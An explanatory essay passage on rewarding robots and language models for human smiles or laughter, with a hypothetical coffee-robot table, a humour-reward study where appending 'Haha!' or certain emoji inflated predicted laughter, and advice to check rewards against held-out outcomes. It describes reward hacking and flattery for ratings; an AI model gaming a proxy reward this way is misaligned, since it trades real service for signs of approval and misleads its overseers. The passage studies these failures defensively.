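On the social-tool view, people smile to greet, thank, reassure and play, so a machine can easily get more smiles by giving people more occasions to do these things. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, software detected a smile at the start of the conversation in 21 cases with a robot and 22 with a human. The researchers think people were returning the robot's expressions. A robot could probably get more smiles just by smiling more.

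Politeness and friendliness can have the same effect in text. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes chatbots that became extremely supportive and cheerful when trained to make users type things like "ha" and "lol". This isn't what someone with a bad plan needs from a chatbot, though it may be pleasant.

Failure can also be funny, as the coffee robot in the university hallway showed. Suppose two robots each serve 1,000 people (all numbers here are invented). The careful one delivers 95% of the coffees and the clumsy one delivers 70%, and both spill the rest. Everybody wants the coffee, but 40% of people smile when they get it and 70% when the robot spills it.

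| | Careful robot | Clumsy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Coffees delivered | 950 | 700 |
| Smiles at deliveries | 380 | 280 |
| Smiles at spills | 35 | 210 |
| Total smiles | 415 | 490 |

The clumsy robot gets 75 more smiles but delivers 250 fewer coffees. A robot trained to maximise smiles would give worse service the better it learned, because it would get the most smiles (700) by spilling every cup and leaving 1,000 people without coffee.

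A program could use the same smiles as evidence of what happened if it had data on how often people smile at each outcome. By Bayes' rule, a smile should raise its estimated probability of a spill by the careful robot from 5% to about 8%, which would justify checking the counter.

A reward for pleasant faces, like the fixed table of emotions, can penalise a machine for making people think. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), face-reading software matched users' actual emotional states only about 24% of the time. More than half of the emotions it detected were negative, mostly anger and disgust, although users reported feeling positive or calm and many were concentrating.

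### Recent systems and cheap laughs

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no system that learns from people's live facial reactions, though it could easily have missed commercial products. *Aura*, the program that uses a webcam to adjust a language model's explanations, comes closest. Its reward is positive when the user seems engaged and negative when the user seems frustrated, confused or bored. But it learned to choose explanations by training on about 25,000 sessions written by another language model. Real users' expressions affect what it does during a conversation but don't train it further.

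Other researchers use a model's prediction of an emotional response as a reward. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a language model to be good-humoured in conversations about office tasks. A second model played the audience, and part of the reward depended on how likely the second model's next reply was to begin with laughter.

Larson found that adding "Haha!" to the end of a message typically made predicted laughter several hundred times more likely, without making the message any wittier. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's smiley-faces, since a sign of amusement took the place of anything amusing. Laughter from the other speaker raised the score too, so Larson removed a list of laughter expressions from both speakers' messages before scoring them. This worked for the expressions on the list, but the list omitted the emoticon "xD" and three emoji, each of which still made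 predicted laughter roughly 80 to 270 times more likely.

Larson found these tricks by testing the reward, and saw no sign that the trained model exploited those that remained. But the final model didn't become much funnier. The humour part of its score rose by 0.009, short of the target of 0.015. Its overall score rose clearly, but mostly for other reasons.

### People who smile to steer

Once people know that a machine responds to smiles, they have a reason to hold back their smiles. Suppose a home robot gets its reward from a child's smiles and can hand out biscuits. If the child keeps a straight face until the second biscuit, the robot will learn to give him two, whereas it would have learned to give him one if he had smiled after the first. He can learn to do this without planning it, because the extra biscuit rewards him for waiting.

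Cui and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation. In their busy hospital, the people who scowl most at the robot could get the most room, at the expense of patients too polite or too ill to scowl.

The lamp seller could protect herself by ignoring winces once everyone had started wincing. Similarly, a program that treats faces as evidence can give less weight to smiles that no longer go with satisfaction. But if the robot is rewarded for smiles, it has no reason to discount them. Even if it learns that the child smiles only to get biscuits, it may still give him biscuits because it is rewarded when he smiles.

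Cui and colleagues warn that companies or campaigners could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent and use the recordings to make the messages more persuasive.

### Checking smiles against something else

The simplest protection is to check whether people got what they wanted. In the coffee example, counting more smiles would only make the company more confident in the wrong robot. If it instead asked 20 customers of each robot whether they received their coffee, and they answered truthfully, the careful robot would score higher about 98 times in 100.

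Jaques and colleagues made this kind of check by asking people which sketches they preferred, and Zadok and colleagues made it by counting crashes. Ratings can go wrong too, since a machine rewarded for high ratings may learn to flatter people or plead for a good score. Keeping some ratings and outcomes out of the reward, and using them only to test the machine, is therefore safer.

The company would also have to measure the smiling rates again whenever the robot's behaviour changed. Suppose people get tired of spills and only 10% still smile at one. A smile is now a sign that the coffee arrived, but a program using the old rates would classify it as a spill. If the robot learns to bow and nearly everyone smiles at the bow, a smile will be as uninformative as one at the service counter. The drift that Jaques and colleagues saw within a single session suggests that the rates can change even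 when the machine's behaviour doesn't.

These checks matter less when laughter is the whole purpose and the machine can't do much else. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes a robot comedian that Heather Knight put on stage in 2010. Cameras tracked the audience's reactions after each line, and the robot used those reactions to choose its next joke. People had written all the jokes, so the worst the robot could do was choose a bad one. But the review suggests that audiences at shows like this may have been judging the novelty as well as the comedy, so a robot comedian could get plenty of smiles on its first night even if its jokes weren't good.
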